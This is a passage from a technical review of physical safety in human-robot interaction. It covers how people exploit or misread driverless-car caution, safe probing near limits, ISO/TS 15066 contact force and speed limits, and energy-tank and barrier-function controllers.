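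People can also exploit a robot's caution. According to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), people in San Francisco block Waymo's driverless taxis, knowing that the car does not move when someone is too close. In January 2026, a man hit the windows of an occupied taxi for six minutes, and it drove away only once he had stepped far enough back. The filter worked as intended, since driving off could have injured him, but the passengers were trapped. Updating the human model would not solve this problem, because a robot that predicted the man's behaviour perfectly could still have no safe way to leave.

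Other people misread the robot's caution. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may come to expect that the car will always stop, and then step into the road at once. In *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024), people who had seen the robot move one time expected it to react every time, and some thought it was broken when it did not. One visitor may have moved around in front of it just to test its tracking. Such behaviour can mislead a robot that learns from every observation.

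Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened at stop signs or traffic lights, where any car would stop, but six happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so caution does not seem to make them more dangerous overall.

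Robots can make their caution easier for people to recognize. The virtual reality review found that when a car brakes early, pedestrians can tell that it is going to give way and feel more comfortable. This supports using control laws that start braking gently at a distance, as the barrier function method does, over laws that brake only at the edge of the safe set.

People do not all adapt to a robot in the same direction. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over several weeks. Some grew more confident as they became familiar with its movements, while others' confidence stayed the same or fell in the third week. Designers therefore can't assume that someone familiar with a robot will be bolder, or more careful, than a newcomer.

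### Probing near a safety limit

A robot could learn how a person behaves faster by provoking a reaction, for example by moving toward them to see whether they step aside. The better model may make every later encounter safer and more efficient. Near a safety limit, however, the test is safe only if the person cooperates, and the robot has not yet learned whether they will.

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) simulated a robot that tried to influence which object a person would reach for. If the person was stubborn, the robot backed off after a few steps and chose another object. The robot collided more often if the person always reached for the robot's apparent target, a behaviour that never appeared in the training data.

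*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) offers a stricter rule. The robot may explore to reduce its uncertainty, but it commits to a trajectory only after checking that the trajectory meets the safety constraints. The framework deals with unknown system parameters in general, not with people. To apply it to a person, the designer would need a bound on the person's reactions that holds before the robot has learned anything. A worst-case limit on human motion is the obvious candidate.

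Under that rule, the robot in the corridor could probe at 2 m but not at 1 m. It would need 64 observations instead of four to learn γ equally well, which takes 3.2 s instead of 0.2 s. The extra 3 s is worth it to avoid experimenting on someone within reach. Applying the estimate at 1 m would still assume that the γ/d² law holds there, but a person who steps aside for a robot 2 m away may freeze when it is much closer. So the robot should not use what it learned at 2 m to justify a smaller margin at 1 m.

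Probing can also change the behaviour the robot is trying to measure, even if the robot never comes too close. Someone who sees a robot repeatedly move toward them and then stop may become nervous, or may learn that it always stops and no longer make room for it.

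## Limiting the harm of contact when separation fails

People sometimes act in ways the human model excluded, and some jobs, such as handing over a tool, require touch. A second layer of protection therefore limits how much harm a contact can do. The energy in this section is physical energy, measured in joules, unlike φ.

ISO 10218-2, which also contains the separation rule, permits contact with a moving robot under a mode called power and force limiting. The force and pressure must stay below limits that depend on the part of the body touched. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition took these limits unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, so the 2016 values still apply.

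### From a force limit to a speed limit

The earliest systems that Thumm and colleagues describe estimated contact forces from motor currents and stopped the robot after it had touched someone. Stopping at that point shortens the contact but often comes too late to reduce the first peak in force. In the example below, the force on a person's face peaks about 9 ms after first contact, or four or five cycles of a 500 Hz controller, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before the collision.

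The standard models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v toward a body part with effective mass m_H. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue. It is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed, which is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H) by conservation of momentum. By then, the kinetic energy has fallen by ½μv², where

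μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

This energy is now in the spring, and a spring compressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F_max:

v_max = F_max/√(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the standard's values for the face as a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg. The standard's formula for estimating the robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For an unloaded Franka Panda arm, this is 5.545 kg, which gives a reduced mass μ of 2.45 kg and a maximum speed v_max of 0.15 m/s. At that speed the arm has 0.064 J of kinetic energy, of which 0.028 J goes into the tissue.

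The table applies the formula to other body parts and the same arm.

| Body region | Force limit for sustained contact | Speed limit, brief impact, body part free to move | Speed limit, body part clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 1.32 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 1.02 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

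For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard doubles the force limits, except for the face, skull and forehead. The last column uses the undoubled limits and treats the body part as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. The standard lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same two-mass model, which would allow 0.69 m/s against a clamped hand. At that speed, a hand that cannot recoil would receive about 450 N instead of 140 N.

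The arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the collision. When Zanella and colleagues calculated it for many poses of the Franka arm, the average speed limit for the face rose from 0.15 to 0.22 m/s. In poses where the effective mass is higher than the standard's estimate, the standard's speed limit is too high. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use the motors to make the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster. This works only if the motors can respond before the force peaks.

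### Whose pain the limits describe

The limits are meant to keep contact below the onset of pain. They come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The doubled limits for fast impacts are extrapolated from these slow tests.

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) consider most existing limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body, using a hand-cranked press for pinching and a pendulum for impacts. With a blunt surface, the force limits they derived for impacts were on average 1.8 times those for pinching. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so doubling the pinching limit for impacts is too generous for some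 parts of the body.

The study sets its limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as the standard does for pinching, so three-quarters of people already feel slight pain at the limit. For an impact on the breastbone, it proposes 110 N, while the standard allows 280 N on the chest. Its statistical model, fitted to 20 people for this test, implies that 110 N would hurt about 61% of men and 91% of women. At 280 N, nearly everyone would feel pain.

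However, none of the participants was injured, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load that first causes pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) found that pain began below the standard's limits but became unbearable only above them. Very few participants had minor bruises afterwards. The current limits therefore seem to allow some pain but prevent most injuries, at least in people like those tested.

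Behrens and colleagues tested only healthy people of working age. Their physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the proposed neck limit is calculated as 1.2 times the temple limit. Children, frail older people and people with medical conditions may tolerate much less.

The limits are being revised. Work on a replacement for ISO/TS 15066 began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a separate draft on machinery in general, is much stricter. It allows up to 120 N for an impact that the same person experiences at most once a day and up to 43 N for sustained contact, and it requires designers to prevent all contact above the shoulders. ISO has referred this draft back to its committee.

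### A barrier on kinetic energy

A barrier function can enforce the speed limit. For a robot that moves along a line at speed v_R and sets its acceleration u, the simplest choice is

φ = ½m_R·v_R² − K_max,

where K_max is the most kinetic energy the robot may carry. Its rate of change is φ̇ = m_R·v_R·u, which does not depend on the person's motion. The command u = 0 always keeps φ from rising, so the cap holds however the person moves. In place of a human model, the designer needs a model of what the person's body can tolerate, which determines K_max.

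The drawback is that the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. Some systems that Thumm and colleagues review therefore switch between separation and force limiting according to the distance. A barrier function can make this transition gradual by allowing more energy at a greater distance d:

φ = ½m_R·v_R² − K_max − βd.

The rate of change is now φ̇ = m_R·v_R·u + β(v_R − v_H), which includes the person's velocity v_H. Suppose β is chosen so that, at the edge of the safe set, a robot approaching a stationary person must brake at 2.5 m/s². If the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and the person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, the robot must brake at 10.5 m/s². Letting the robot move faster at a distance therefore again requires the designer to make assumptions about the person's motion.

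Even a constant cap does not limit the force of every collision, because v in the collision model is the relative speed, and the cap limits only the robot's contribution to it. If a person walks face first into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 690 N, more than ten times the limit.

The speed limit also depends on which part of the body the robot might hit and whether the person could be trapped. Without that information, the controller has to use the limit for hitting a trapped person's face, which is 0.10 m/s for the Franka arm. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the robot could move more than ten times as fast if a perception system established that only the person's arm or torso was at risk and that the person could not be trapped. Most factories lack such a system. Where one exists, mistaking a face for a shoulder makes the speed limit far too high.

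### Passivity and energy tanks

A speed limit before contact does not stop the motors from pushing afterwards. A robot is passive if the energy it gives out never exceeds the energy it stored at the start plus whatever its surroundings have put in. Passivity ensures stable contact with any object or person that is also passive, so the controller does not need a model of how they respond. Controllers that change their stiffness during a task can add energy and lose passivity.

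An energy tank restores it by tracking in software how much energy the controller may still add. The controller withdraws energy from the tank whenever it adds energy to the robot, and it cannot add more once the tank is empty. If the arm starts at rest and the tank holds 0.028 J with no refilling, the controller can pass at most 0.028 J to a person's face.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses such a tank to filter the reference control. The method also counts the energy a person adds by pushing the robot, and it can change the limit according to the nearest body part. It requires the robot's total kinetic energy to stay below what the tissue may absorb, which for the face means 0.028 J instead of 0.064 J. Zanella and colleagues consider this requirement too strict in general, but it is the right one for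 a clamped body part.

They also warn that passivity does not prove safety. A controller whose tank starts with 100 J is still passive, but that is enough energy to accelerate an effective mass of 5.5 kg to 6 m/s. If the tank starts with too little energy, the robot may not be able to finish its task. Limiting total energy does not control how quickly the robot releases it, so some designs also limit power. One uses barrier functions to bound the tank's power, but it cannot strictly enforce chosen upper limits on energy and power at the same time.

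*Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) describes a controller that limits energy without an energy tank. It holds each joint near its target with a virtual spring and damper. It calculates the total of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the virtual springs, and softens the springs as that total approaches the limit. If a push makes the arm move too fast, the controller adds damping.

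Saqib and colleagues tested their controller by pushing the shoulder of a TALOS humanoid, with an energy limit of 0.15 J for the arm. An ordinary controller reached 0.17 J, while the new controller stayed below the limit. With the new controller, the arm gave way by 0.47 radians instead of 0.185 and took 4.30 s instead of 1.52 s to return. The limit was only a test value. The standard's force limits correspond to 0.13 J for a clamped hand and 0.028 J for a face, so 0.15 J would be too high for either. Saqib and colleagues leave the choice of limit to another program.

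### When a push takes the robot outside the safe set

Contact can also move the robot into states where an ordinary barrier function works badly. Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, start from an existing energy-based barrier:

φ = ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ − κ·c(q).

Here q lists the joint angles and M(q) is the inertia matrix, so the first term is the arm's kinetic energy. The function c(q) is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its edge, so the arm has to slow down as it approaches the edge. If the constant κ is small enough, φ ≤ 0 also keeps the arm below a chosen speed.

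Apart from friction, which only helps, the rate of change is

φ̇ = q̇ᵀ(u − g − κ∇c),

where u is the vector of motor torques and g is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity. The usual rule requires φ̇ ≤ −αφ. Suppose a person pushes the arm out of the region and holds it there. φ is then positive, so the rule requires it to fall, but q̇ is zero and no torque can change φ at that instant.

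The problem begins before the arm stops, because the force needed to lower φ at a given rate grows as the arm slows. For a robot moving along a line, lowering φ by 0.5 J per second takes an extra force of 1 N at 0.5 m/s, 10 N at 0.05 m/s and 100 N at 0.005 m/s. This force must oppose the motion, so it reverses whenever the robot changes direction. Shaw Cortez and colleagues warn that such a controller may be dangerous to a person who has pushed the robot out of its safe set. When motor force is limited, the outcome depends on the controller's fallback for states with no safe command.

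Their own controller uses the reference control well inside the region and blends it with a safe command near the edge. At the edge and beyond, it applies

u = g + κ∇c,

which supports the arm's weight and pushes it back like a spring. Outside the region, φ can then rise by no more than the work the person does on the arm, so the arm is passive there. If the person lets go, it returns to the region, except in unusual poses where ∇c is zero. The controller uses a formula, so there is no optimization problem that could fail. The proof assumes motors strong enough to apply the torque, and they leave motor limits to later work.

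The paper tests the method on a six-joint Hebi arm. A person pushed the arm out of its region, including into a singular pose, in which it cannot move in some direction, and the arm returned each time. It resisted when the person tried to move it too fast inside the region. In another test, in which the reference control directed the arm out of the region, φ briefly rose above zero because of noise and sampling. The paper plots motor commands but not contact forces, so the results cannot be compared with the body-region limits. The restoring push could also trap someone standing between the arm and its region, unless κ is small enough to keep the force tolerable.

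### Force, energy and power as measures of injury

How well a limit protects people depends on whether the quantity it limits predicts harm. In the studies that Zanella and colleagues review, the energy needed to fracture a skull varied less with the speed of loading than the peak force did, which makes energy a useful measure of severe injury. However, the data come mainly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about when a living person begins to bruise.

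Energy is a poor measure of pain. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but the needle hurts far more because it concentrates that energy on a tiny area. Some measures of head injury use power, because damage also depends on how fast the tissue deforms. For the light contacts that a collaborative robot is supposed to allow, the most direct evidence supports limits on force and pressure. An energy limit is easier to enforce, but the designer must derive it from a force limit and an assumed tissue stiffness.

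The limits also describe only single contacts. Zanella and colleagues point out that people who guide a robot or carry objects with it may be strained by long or repeated loading, which a collision model does not cover.

### Sharp tools, heavy loads and falls

The force limits assume a contact area of about 1 cm². A screwdriver with a 1 mm² tip that presses with 10 N produces 1,000 N/cm², several times the highest pressure limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching at any point on the body. The robot could obey the force limit for the face and still puncture the skin. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, but a robot may need a sharp tool for its job. In that case, the tool needs a guard or the robot needs to stay far enough from people.

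A heavy load makes a clamped contact much worse. If the robot's effective mass rises from 5.5 to 25 kg, the speed limit for a clamped hand falls from 0.22 to 0.10 m/s. For a hand that can move freely, the limit barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.34 m/s, because the light hand is pushed aside. At that speed the loaded robot has 22 J of kinetic energy, and the hand's tissue absorbs only about 0.5 J of it. The rest can drive the hand into a table or another machine, where it becomes clamped. Some loads are dangerous at any speed, and ISO excludes the hazards of handling molten metal and acids from the standard.

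Robot falls involve far more energy than these limits allow. If a 100 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, gravity releases about 880 J. The standard's limit for an impact on the chest corresponds to about 1.6 J in the tissue. Saqib and colleagues leave gravitational energy out of their limit because they assume the controller supports the robot's weight, which it no longer does in a fall. A light bump can also make a person fall, and ISO excludes injuries from such falls from its draft limits.

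An energy tank could cause a humanoid to fall if the tank ran empty while the robot was trying to regain its balance. The designer can exempt the balance controller from the tank, but then the tank no longer limits the energy the legs can add.
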